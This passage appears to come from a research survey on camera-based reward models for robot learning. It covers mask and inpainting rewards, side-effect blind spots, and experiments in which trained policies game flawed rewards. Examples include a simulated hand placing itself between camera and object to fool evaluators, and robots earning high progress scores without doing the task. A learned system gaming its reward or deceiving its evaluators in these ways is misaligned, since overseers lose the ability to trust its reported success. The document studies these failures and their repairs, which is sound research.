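reward = 2 / (1 + e^(−10 × share)) − 1

The second line is a scaled sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Only its upper half applies here because the share is never negative. A target that fills 1% of the image gives a reward of about 0.05, one that fills 10% gives 0.46, and one that fills half gives 0.99. The curve is meant to help the robot when the target is far away and the mask hardly changes from step to step. Near zero, each additional pixel adds five times as much reward as it would if the reward were simply the share. Beyond a share of about 29%, each additional pixel adds less than it would under that simpler reward.

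This term replaces the distance in an older formula, which also gives a bonus of 5 when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the target and the attempt ends. The designers also subtract 1 per step to speed up training, and this discourages hovering. Without the subtraction, a robot hovering where the target fills a tenth of the image would collect 0.46 per step, and after eleven steps it would have collected more than the bonus for arriving (ignoring the discount factor).

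For picking things up, the mask earns a reward only when it lies in the part of the image between the gripper's fingers, where an object should be just before a good grasp. The total reward at each step is

−1.1 + reach + contact + lift + goal.

The reach term is the mask reward, which stops once both fingers touch the target. The contact term gives 10 for the first touch with both fingers and 0.1 for each later one. The lift term rises towards 1 as the target nears a height of 30 cm, and the goal term gives 10 when the target reaches that height.

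Suppose the arm knocks a toy duck off the table on its way to an apple. The apple's mask is the same as it would have been otherwise, the fingers touch the apple at the same moment, and the apple rises to the same height. Every reward term depends only on the apple, so the total reward doesn't change. The policy, however, receives the full colour image and could learn where the duck is.

What happens to the duck doesn't affect the reward as long as the duck is out of the way. If it is in the way, the penalty of 1 per step discourages the robot from going around it. When the apple fills a tenth of the image, each extra step of reaching lowers the total reward by 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, so a four-step detour around the duck lowers it by about 2.2, nearly half the bonus for arriving in the reaching task. With a real object detector, a duck in front of the apple could also shrink the apple's mask, and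 then shoving the duck aside would increase the reward.

The results show that the method works. The trained arms reached their targets in 99.9% of trials, including targets they had not seen in training, but they were trained on the ordinary distance reward and used the mask only as an input to specify which object to reach. A separate test provides fairer evidence for the mask reward. Arms trained on that reward took about as many steps to reach the target as arms trained on the distance reward, and their training was more stable.

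In the pick-up experiment, eleven training runs used the mask as both input and reward, and nine ended with success rates above 90%. Only two of eleven did so when the policy received the target's 3D position and the reward was based on distance. Shahriar and colleagues explain that a distance reward gives the arm no incentive to line up its fingers, and in the failed runs the arm hovered near the object without grasping it. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in their inputs. A third group, with the mask as input and distance as reward, also did better than the 3D-position group, so the reward can't explain the whole gap.

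On a real arm, whether the agent learned depended on the quality of the mask. With a detector called Detic, the arm learned to reach its targets in 60,000 steps. With another, Grounding DINO, it never did, because the detector often detected the target where there was none and, as Shahriar and colleagues report, the agent tried to exploit the reward from these false detections. A mask that hides irrelevant objects can therefore also produce a reward when the target is absent.

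In every attempt at the pick-up task, two to four other objects lay on the table, and the robot could have knocked them over. The paper measures reaching accuracy, steps per attempt and pick-up success, but not how many other objects the robot disturbed.

The formula alone proves that the blind spot exists, but not how many other objects a trained arm would knock to the floor. An arm that comes down from above might hardly touch them, and clutter that jams the gripper would slow it down, which gives it some incentive to be careful. An arm that sweeps low across the table might knock everything off. We can't tell from the design which behavior training will produce. A simulator already tracks every object's position, so counting the displaced ones would take almost no extra work.

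### Painting the robot out

WHIRL is based on the view that what a robot does to its surroundings matters more than how it moves. Its software finds the human or robot in each video frame, cuts it out, and fills the hole with material copied from other frames, a step called inpainting. An action-recognition network then turns each edited video into a list of numbers. The robot's score is the distance between its list and the person's, and lower is better. The robot tries variations on the person's movement, keeps the ten best, and uses them to generate the next round.

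Unlike the mask reward, this reward can register that the robot handled the wrong object. In a test on drawers, the average cost was highest when the robot never touched a drawer, lower when it opened the wrong one or stopped halfway, and lowest when it matched the demonstration. Inpainting removes the arm from the picture, along with any evidence of how hard it pushed or how its elbow moved. It can also hide changes to other objects. If a vase breaks behind the arm, the software may fill that part of the picture from an earlier frame, when the vase was still whole. The shards would then appear only if the arm moved away before the recording ended.

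WHIRL also trains a separate exploration policy, which looks for actions that make a large visible difference. It scores a run by the greatest distance between any two of its edited frames, after the same kind of encoding. Without this policy, success fell from 83% to 60% on drawers and from 92% to 73% on doors. But smashing a vase also makes a large visible difference, so the score could reward it. Bahl and colleagues expect changes to be "meaningful and not destructive" because the robot stays close to what the person did. That is a reasonable hope for a drawer in a tidy kitchen, but it depends on the demonstration, since the score does nothing to discourage damage.

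Another criticism is that erasing the hand discards useful information. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, point out that a hand approaching a drawer signals progress even before the drawer moves. They trained reward models on kitchen videos to estimate task progress from a single image, then tested whether the models could put frames from a gripper's attempts in the right order. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.558 for raw images and 0.605 for inpainted images. The best result, 0.614, came from inpainted images with a green dot marking the position of the hand or gripper.

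On these numbers, removing the hand's appearance helped about five times as much as restoring its position. The test used only 25 gripper recordings, so the small gain from restoring position is weak evidence by itself. It has some support from a real robot learning to open a drawer, where the reward with the dot beat both alternatives. But that robot chose only how far to extend its arm, so the experiment provides little evidence about more complicated movements. A dot at the top of the gripper also restores very little of what the inpainting removed, since it carries no information about force or the position of the elbow.

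Inpainting can also fail. In *VIEW*, Jonnavittula, Parekh and Losey (2024) compared their method with WHIRL, which they rebuilt from its published description because they could find no public code. Their inpainting network left parts of the robot in several frames, even after extra training on 400 pictures of the robot. These leftovers changed the picture as the robot moved, so the robot could earn high exploration rewards without moving the object. It often settled on positions far from the object. Even when it grasped the object, the reward differed little between grasping and finishing the task.

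This happened in a competitor's reconstruction of WHIRL, and Jonnavittula and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results, so it isn't evidence that WHIRL itself had the problem. Still, it shows that erasing part of the robot can be worse than erasing all of it or none of it, because a designer who believes the robot is gone has no reason to check whether it can still earn a reward by waving.

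### Keeping only the objects

VIEW replaced the inpainted reward with a more direct one. Its software finds the object the person handled, tags it, and records its position at a few key moments of the demonstration. It does the same for the robot's attempt. The reward at each moment is the negative distance in pixels between the two positions, so the robot has to move the tagged object as the person did.

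VIEW's designers explain in a footnote that the reward doesn't change if the robot moves any object other than the tagged one. They consider this an advantage, and for their purpose it is. A reward that compares general actions might give a robot credit for moving a kettle when it should have moved a cup, since both are "moving". VIEW's reward gives no credit for moving the kettle, but it also doesn't penalize the robot for doing so, as long as the cup ends up in the right place.

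The tagged object's position in the image doesn't show its orientation, so a cup lying on its side can score like one standing up, and the designers acknowledge that the method can't handle tasks such as pouring. During an attempt, the software locates the object only at key moments, often three or four, and interpolates its position between them. This was enough for the tasks they chose. In cluttered scenes, the robot reproduced the demonstration in nearly all of 12 trials, with less than half an hour of learning each time, though the success count didn't measure what happened to the clutter.

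GORDON keeps more of the scene. It turns each frame into a graph in which every detected object is a node with a class (such as "shoe") and a box that gives its position and size. Links between nodes hold the distances between objects. GORDON blanks the robot's node and removes its links. A network compresses the graph into a list of numbers. The reward is the negative distance between that list and the average list for the final frames of the demonstrations, plus a bonus when a separate classifier detects success.

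A vase that the detector recognizes stays in this graph. When the network combines the nodes, it gives an object that has moved twice the weight of one that hasn't, for the rest of the run. In a scene with a vase, a shelf and a cup that the robot has already moved, the vase starts with a quarter of the total weight. If the robot then bumps the vase along the table, the vase's share rises to two fifths. Whether the score falls depends on what the network has learned, and it may have learned little about sliding vases if none slid in the demonstrations.

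This reward does not register damage that leaves an object's class and bounding box unchanged. A cracked or paint-covered vase has the same node as an intact one. Protopapa and colleagues describe the insensitivity to colour as "expected and desired", and their recolouring test shows why they want it. But a filter that removes the colour of the wallpaper also removes the stain on the carpet. If the vase shatters, the effect on the reward depends on how the detector handles the pieces. The experiments did not test this because a simulator supplied perfect labels.

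A picture of the goal can protect bystanders in a way that a tag can't. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, break each image into "particles", each of which records the position, size and appearance of a small region. Their Chamfer reward compares the particles in the current image with those in an image of the finished task. In its basic form, the Chamfer distance matches each particle in one image to the nearest in the other, averages the gaps, and then does the same in the other direction. (Their version also corrects for several particles sharing one match, and can use one measure to find matches and another to score them.)

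Suppose a cup and a vase lie on a line, each represented by one particle, and the goal picture shows the cup at 2 and the vase at 8. If the robot puts the cup at 2 but pushes the vase to 5, the cup's gap is 0 and the vase's is 3, so the average is 1.5 in each direction and the reward falls. Because it shows the vase in its place, the goal picture acts as a partial frame condition without anyone having to write a rule about vases.

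This protection has limits. With twenty particles instead of two, the same displaced vase would add only 0.15 to each average, which a robot under time pressure might well accept. The goal picture can also include details that nobody wants to enforce, such as the pose of the robot's arm. The robot can then earn a reward for copying that pose, unless the designer drops the arm's particles from the sum. The designer therefore still has to decide what to include in the comparison, and usually excludes the robot's own body first.

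### Where the camera stands

A fixed camera also filters out information, even when nobody edits its images. Every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel, so a single picture doesn't record how far the gripper is from the object behind it.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind ran into this problem while training simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the policy kept doing it. The team then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

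This is the real counterpart of the cup held in mid-air in front of the shelf. The hand exploited the blind spot to earn reward, whereas the arm that knocks over the duck gains nothing from the duck's fall.

Another remedy is to add cameras. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, trained reward models to detect success in a basket-shaped workspace, using three cameras so that an arm blocking one view would be less likely to hide the result. They trimmed the images only slightly, from 132 to 128 pixels, which removes about 6% of the area if it applies to both sides. The models were right about 90% of the time. A crop this small is a reminder to look at the numbers before calling a crop a blind spot. (A bad view can also cost an honest robot its reward: Liang and colleagues found that most evaluators withheld credit for placing a bottle opener in a drawer when a wrist camera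 missed the placement.)

RoboCat's larger omission is in how it defines success. The designers consider only tasks that can be judged from the last state. For "insert the apple into the bowl", any final state with the apple in the bowl counts as a success, even if there is a banana on the floor. Adding cameras wouldn't change that result, because it is correct under the definition.

RoboCat learns by imitating recorded runs instead of maximizing a reward, so it uses its reward models in an unusual way, to pick out successful runs. The last image of one successful run can then serve as the goal image for another. A messy success can therefore enter the training data as an example of the task done properly. RoboCat also trains on failed runs, labelled with the endings they actually reached, so a careless motion can enter the data whether or not the run succeeded. This process doesn't search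 for careless motions that score well, so it encourages them less than reinforcement learning on the same verdicts would.

### When blindness protects

Some researchers argue that filtering can be a safety measure as well as a convenience, because an agent has less reason to manipulate something that can't affect its reward.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They focus on parts of the world they call delicate, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate manipulation can easily do harm. One example is what a person wants. A system that recommends posts can get more clicks by finding posts that suit a user, or by changing what the user wants so that they click more.

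Suppose a user clicks on 10% of political posts, and a month of such posts would raise this to 14%. In ordinary training, the system earns reward for the extra four points. Farquhar and colleagues would draw a causal diagram and remove the path that runs from the system's actions through the user's interests to the reward. In practice, training would score next month's posts using the interests the user would have had without the system's influence. The click rate in that calculation stays at 10%, so the system earns no extra reward by changing the user's interests.

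This is more selective than a mask because it leaves out only the system's own effect on the user's interests. The reward can still depend on the interests themselves, so someone who already loves politics still gets political posts. But the designer needs a causal model good enough to estimate what would have happened without the system's influence, whereas a mask requires only an object detector.

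Even so, the argument applies to robots. Erasing the arm from the footage prevents the robot's own appearance from earning a reward, and the leftover pixels in the VIEW team's reconstruction show what can happen when its appearance still affects the reward. The argument even applies to the vase. If the engineer adds a detector and deducts points whenever it finds shards, the robot can avoid the deduction by being careful or by sweeping the shards under the table, out of the camera's view. Without that deduction, the robot would have no reason to hide them.

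The objection is that people care about the vase, and a robot can break it without trying to. When the vase stands between the arm and the shelf, the robot still gains from taking the shorter route, even after every causal path through the vase is cut. Farquhar and colleagues recognize this limit. Their method suits things that are fairly robust as long as nobody is trying to change them, but a vase near a moving arm is easily broken by accident.

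A reward can't protect things that have been removed from its input, so they need other protection. In the VIEW experiments, people provided some of that protection by putting the objects back in place after every attempt while the robot was searching for a grasp. The arm also moved under a compliance controller, which makes it give way on contact, to prevent damage to the robot and the objects.

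## Training experiments with visual reward models on robots

To find out how a reward's blind spots affect a robot's behaviour, researchers need to train the robot and keep a separate record of what it does. Luo and colleagues did this in *CriticHack*, using reward models that evaluated runs from camera images and a simulator that recorded how far each object had actually moved.

### Opening the wrong drawer

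In the first task, a simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if it doesn't succeed and the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it began. In most other failures, the arm makes little progress.

The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 runs. They repeated this training several times with each reward, keeping everything else the same.

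The main reward model was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*ROBOMETER*, 2026) trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. It takes an instruction and eight frames of video, and estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. The reward in *CriticHack* was the estimated probability of completion at the last frame. A control group was instead rewarded for true completion, measured as the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

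Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, and both rose in all five repetitions. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. After three more repetitions with each reward, the gap in wrong-object failures was 8.3 points. A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 tries.

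A second reward model had the same effect. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade progress from 1 to 5 based on a whole recording. Training against the larger model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points.

In an experiment with a second starting policy and another cabinet layout, Luo and colleagues ran each policy from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five repetitions with Robometer, 302 runs that had been ordinary failures became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. The robot had learned to pull a drawer but often pulled the wrong one. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed this and thought that training was going well.

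The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the scene and ran the simulator-trained policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained against Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and true completion has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero.

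### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Before training, an engineer would normally check whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer had a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.850, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

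The overall figure is a weighted average, and easy cases dominate it. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, only 72 were wrong-object failures. The other 352 were easy to recognize, and Robometer's AUROC against them was 0.914. So

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the total would still be about 0.76. Robometer did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes in the second starting policy's runs before, during and after training, with an AUROC of 0.372 between the two. The overall AUROC was still 0.813, even though 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs had opened the wrong drawer.

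This qualifies an earlier result that supports testing reward models on recordings. In experiments on three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced policies with higher task success, with a correlation of 0.83. Task success also rose in *CriticHack*, so the two results are compatible. But an average over recordings gives little weight to a rare kind of failure, which training can make common.

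The upper drawer is in plain view of the camera, so the information about the drawers was lost later. To find out where, Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of run scored close to zero, so Robometer does use the instruction. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and runs that had opened the top one averaged 0.60, the reverse of the correct order. RoboReward-8B also scored them in the wrong order, by a smaller margin. These models can match a video to an instruction to open a drawer, but they don't connect "middle" or "top" to a particular drawer.

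A sharper camera or wider crop would therefore not have helped. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting a run's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under the real instruction, but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes even more consistently.

Luo and colleagues blame the training data. Robometer did learn from mismatched examples, which pair a recording of one task with the instruction for another and should receive a progress score of zero. In 97.6% of pairs from new scenes, it picked the recording that matched the instruction. But two different tasks usually differ in more than one object, so a model can often choose correctly without knowing which drawer is which. They recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates such examples by editing images to show the gripper approaching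 or holding the wrong object, and *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) fine-tunes Robometer on counterfactual data.

### Predicting the damage before training

The tilt described in the theory section explains the extra failures. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more frequent if its reward is above average. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the mean over all runs was 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one, as long as it scored higher than the runs it replaced, which were mostly runs where the arm had achieved little.

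An engineer can test a proposed reward without training on it. The engineer runs the starting policy, labels each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all the runs with the reward. If the wrong-object runs have a higher mean score than the runs they compete with, training should make them more frequent. The test took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one full round of training. On a real robot, a person can label the runs by watching the videos.

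The second task shows why the phrase "the runs they compete with" needs some care. The robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose mostly by position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, and the outcome depends on which position earns the higher score.

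Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher, whichever cube the robot used. When the decoy was a similar red, a target stacked from the first position scored 0.55 on average, and a decoy stacked from the second scored 0.67. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks in this arrangement, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and the rate fell from 18% to zero.

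The third, less obvious prediction was that low scores for stacking blue decoys would also make the policy less likely to stack reddish ones, since it used nearly the same position habit with both. Luo and colleagues put the decoy back in the high-scoring position but made it blue in half of the training runs. Robometer distinguished blue cubes from red ones and scored blue stacks about as low as runs with no stack. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

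The similar red was 90% of the way from the blue to the target's red, so part of this failure is poor colour discrimination. That doesn't explain the failure with the drawers, which a person could easily tell apart by position.

The test was correct in all nine studies, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The nine studies aren't independent, since they cover only two tasks and five of them use the drawers. Choosing the right comparison also took some insight. In the arrangement with the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 against 0.34 for all runs, so the rule used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase.

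The predictions match the direction of the measured changes better than their size. For Robometer and the first starting policy, reweighting the initial runs predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points. They rose by 10.9 points in the main experiment and by 10.2 over all eight repetitions. Reweighting also predicted that true completion would fall by 2.5 points, but it rose by 1.9, which could be noise.

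Stronger optimization can also make the robot worse at its task. In a version of the experiment that used less compute, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to refine into movements. In one set of 64 drawer trials, training this selector against Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54, a change an engineer would notice. But wrong-object failures clearly rose in only 11 of 29 such settings, some of which used an older reward model called LIV, and in none of the six drawer settings with LIV.

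### A repair that makes the reward blind

Wrong-object failures score highly because an object has moved, and Robometer doesn't check that it is the right one. To fix this, after each run Luo and colleagues restored the saved simulator state for each of the eight frames, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its original position, rendered the images again, and gave those to Robometer. They left the robot and the named object unchanged.

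The edited images of a wrong-object failure show the upper drawer back where it started and the middle drawer still shut. The mean score of these failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19. The other failures now averaged about 0.20, so opening the wrong drawer earned no more reward than achieving nothing.

Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone badly, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for Robometer without the repair. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help, so the benefit came from moving them back.

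Robometer had been rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object. The repair hides that movement from Robometer, so it no longer directly raises or lowers the score. If the robot in the cup example smashed the vase, this method would still show Robometer an intact vase on the side table when scoring the run.

For this reason, the most useful figures in *CriticHack* may be those counted regardless of whether the task succeeded. A run in which the robot opens both drawers counts as a success, so the wrong-object rate excludes it. Luo and colleagues therefore also counted every run in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

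| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First starting policy** | | | |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| **Second starting policy** | | | |
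| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
| True completion, paid at every step | +13.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 |
| Success classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Robometer × success classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 | +2.1 |

(The published recipe rewards estimated progress at each step, subtracts 1 per step, and ends the run when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The success classifier is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that Luo and colleagues fitted to outcomes labelled by the simulator.)

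True completion accurately measures whether the robot did what the instruction asked, but it ignores the upper drawer. With the first starting policy, training on true completion increased how often the robot opened that drawer by 5.0 points. Training on the re-rendered reward, which ignores the drawer for a different reason, produced almost the same increase. Both increases are only just distinguishable from zero. With the second starting policy, the rewards based on true completion and on the success classifier produced no detectable increase.

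This is roughly how indifference should look, since the result depends on what the robot's successful movements already do. Over all eight repetitions with true completion, the success rate rose by 14.5 points, and the robot also opened the upper drawer in about a quarter of the additional successes. With Robometer, it did so in about half of them.

Luo and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of punishing the movement, with a rule that set the reward to zero if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes broke this rule, because a robot opening one drawer usually nudges the others. Training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 runs. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but mostly because the robot had stopped doing anything useful.

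That takes the frame condition too literally. Luo and colleagues report only one training run with the condition, using a 1 mm limit, so a looser limit might work. The 20 mm threshold they used to decide whether the upper drawer had opened would be a natural choice.

### The wrong object in a cluttered scene

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, had found the same type of error in a competitor. They trained a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm started with a general-purpose policy called π₀, which succeeded 20% of the time. Training took about 40 minutes of robot time and adjusted the noise that π₀ turns into movements. The reward model also determined when an attempt ended, by classifying it as a success.

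Success rose to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward-4B, the smaller of the two RoboReward models. The difference came from which attempts each model counted as successes during training. RoboReward counted 51, of which 6 were real and 45 false. It gave many of the false ones the top grade of 5 even though the arm had handled something other than the bowl. Robometer counted 18, all of them real.

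The policy trained with RoboReward improved its success rate from 20% to 55%, even though 88% of the successes credited to it were false. This resembles the drawer result, where a faulty reward also raised task success. The comparison can't go further because Liang and colleagues report success rates over 20 trials, but not how often each trained policy picked up the wrong thing.

The camera recorded which object the arm had moved, so the information about the bowl was again lost in the reward model. An example in *TrustRoboReward* (2026) supports this. The robot was told to put an onion in a pot, but it put an egg there and left the onion on the table. RoboReward-8B still gave the run 5 out of 5. The example was chosen to show off a rival model, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

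A second task on the same table produced a different error. The arm had to put an ear of corn in a pot and then put the lid on, but π₀ tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave this a 5, which moved the robot on to the second stage. The policy trained with RoboReward dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack and did no better than the 20% it started with, while training with Robometer reached 70%. It is harder to tell where the information was lost in this task, since a pot inside a rack may be partly hidden. But Robometer rarely accepted these attempts, which suggests that the images contained enough information to distinguish them from successful ones.

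Robometer made no false positives with the bowl but couldn't tell one drawer from another. This is probably because a bowl looks different from the other things on a table, while drawers in a cabinet look alike and can be identified only by position. The stacking results support this explanation, since Robometer easily distinguished a blue cube from a red one but did poorly at distinguishing a reddish cube from a red one. A reward model that does well in one kind of clutter may therefore fail in another.

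### When the reward model thinks the robot has succeeded

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, in which robots began with random movements and no demonstrations, so the reward model was their only source of guidance. They compared several reward models on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. These included their own model, SOLE-R1, which writes out its reasoning about each frame before estimating progress, and general-purpose models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

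For each task, they compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress that the reward model estimated during a run, averaged over runs, and true success is calculated the same way from the real reward. If both are low, the reward model's estimates correctly reflect the robot's failure, but they haven't given the robot enough guidance to improve. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has found a way to get high estimates without succeeding at the task.

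GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed in the second way. On many tasks, robots trained with these models reliably received high progress estimates but almost never completed the task. A robot might hold its gripper in front of an object, and the model would register the object as lifted. SOLE-R1 mostly failed in the first way. Robots trained with it reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

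Schroeder and colleagues also watched 100 runs and sorted the failures by cause. Three types of error recurred with every model:

- **Missed brief events.** A latch releases or a button clicks, and the change is too small to notice or happens between the frames that the model receives. This caused 34% of SOLE-R1's failures and 14% of GPT-5's.
- **Incomplete views.** The gripper blocks the wrist camera, or only one camera shows clearly whether the robot has grasped the object. This caused 29% of SOLE-R1's failures and 11% of GPT-5's.
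- **Appearance shortcuts.** The gripper is near the handle, or the object is lined up with its target, and the model counts this as progress. This caused 15% of SOLE-R1's failures and 18% of GPT-5's.

In a fourth type of failure, the model reports success although the images contradict it. This was the most common error for GPT-5, at 42%, but accounted for only 9% of SOLE-R1's failures.

Frame sampling can miss a brief event, and a camera with an incomplete view doesn't capture all the evidence. With appearance shortcuts and false claims of success, the evidence reaches the reward model but the reward doesn't reflect it, as happened with the drawers.

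SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores when it lacked clear evidence of what had happened, so robots went unrewarded for real progress. Missing evidence could also hide an accident. On the real robot, the system recorded one frame per second, and GPT-5 and Gemini received only half of those frames because they took 8 or 9 seconds to judge each one. Later frames would still show a broken vase, but a hard bump that left no visible mark could be missed if it happened between frames.

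When Schroeder and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini images from the wrist camera as well as the external one, the robots learned less, and the models sometimes reported several robots in the scene. In the main comparison, the researchers therefore gave GPT-5 and Gemini only the external view, while SOLE-R1 received both. This was the most favourable choice for each model, but the experiment therefore compares whole pipelines, and one can't attribute the difference in results to SOLE-R1's reasoning alone.

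A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 without its recordings of realistic failures, keeping only near-expert runs and copies of those runs with parts played backwards. Robots trained with this version more often learned to look successful, for instance by hovering near the right object. A model trained on few failed attempts may not learn to distinguish being near a handle from having pulled it.

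### Few tasks, and narrow measures of harm

*CriticHack* has the best controls of these experiments, but it covers only two tasks in simulation and one of them on a real robot. Its policies were small and specific to each task, which made it practical to repeat the training many times. They also succeeded less than a quarter of the time at the start. Under the tilt, this matters because a starting policy with many low-scoring failures leaves more room for any outcome that looks like progress to become more common. A general-purpose policy that already succeeds in most of its runs might show a smaller effect, but none of the experiments tested this with the same care.

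The repair also depends on the simulator. With a real robot, nobody can rewind the scene and put the other drawer back in each frame, although editing the images with software might work. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by training in simulation and using the real arm only for testing.

Hardly any of these experiments measured damage to objects unrelated to the task. In one SOLE-R1 task, a real robot arm has to touch a strawberry near a box and a can. A run counts as a success if the gripper touches the strawberry at any moment, even if it knocks over the box and the can on the way.

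## Tests of reward models on recorded robot video

Experiments that train robots against a reward model have covered only a few tasks and models. To compare dozens of models on dozens of tasks, researchers film robots at work, have people label what happened, and check each model's scores against the labels. Every model scores the same footage, and no policy changes its behaviour to raise the score, so the tests are inexpensive and their results are easy to compare. However, they can reveal only the errors that the recordings trigger.

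The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a detailed test of this kind, RRM-Bench-1K. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, such as putting books back on a shelf. Learned policies controlled the robots, so nobody staged the failures. The videos come from fewer than 250 runs, because up to three cameras filmed each run and each view counts as a separate video.

### Labelling the task and the view separately

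The annotators split each instruction into conditions, such as a particular book being on the shelf. They then marked when the robot met a condition, lost it, or tried and failed to meet one in each run. Software turned these marks into a score over time, called the task state. If the robot shelves two books and then sweeps the shelf off the table, the task state rises twice, then drops to zero.

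The annotators also judged whether each camera view showed enough to assess the task. They found the evidence sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28, so over a third of single views left out something important. They determined the task state separately, from whichever views showed the decisive conditions, so a successful placement counts as a success even in footage from a camera that missed it. Liang and colleagues could therefore compare two views of the same run in which only the evidence differed.

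The conditions come from the instruction, so a vase broken on a side table would not change the task state. RRM-Bench-1K tests a model's ability to detect whether the robot did what it was told, so a model could score perfectly while ignoring side effects.

Four sets of videos, called contrast suites, separate success from the things that usually accompany it. In the first, the robot makes the right motion without the intended effect, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In the second, it handles objects smoothly but breaks a constraint, such as by placing an item in the wrong basket. In the third, it achieves something and later undoes it. In the fourth, the cameras missed something decisive.

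Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialized for robots, including Robometer, RoboReward and SOLE-R1. Seven were general-purpose vision-language models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one returns probabilities over fixed answers. The general-purpose models were given two kinds of query. In a pair query, the model received two frames taken a second apart and had to classify the task as having moved forward or backward. In a sequence query, it received a frame from every second of the video and scored each from 0 to 100.

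### A drop looks like a setback, a wrong placement like progress

The main test is whether a model's score moves in the same direction as the task state. The task state changes in 17,381 one-second steps of the videos but falls in only 1,702 of them. A model that always answered "rising" would be right 90% of the time, so plain accuracy is not very informative.

Liang and colleagues therefore used a measure called Macro-F1. For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicts. F1 combines the two:

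F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

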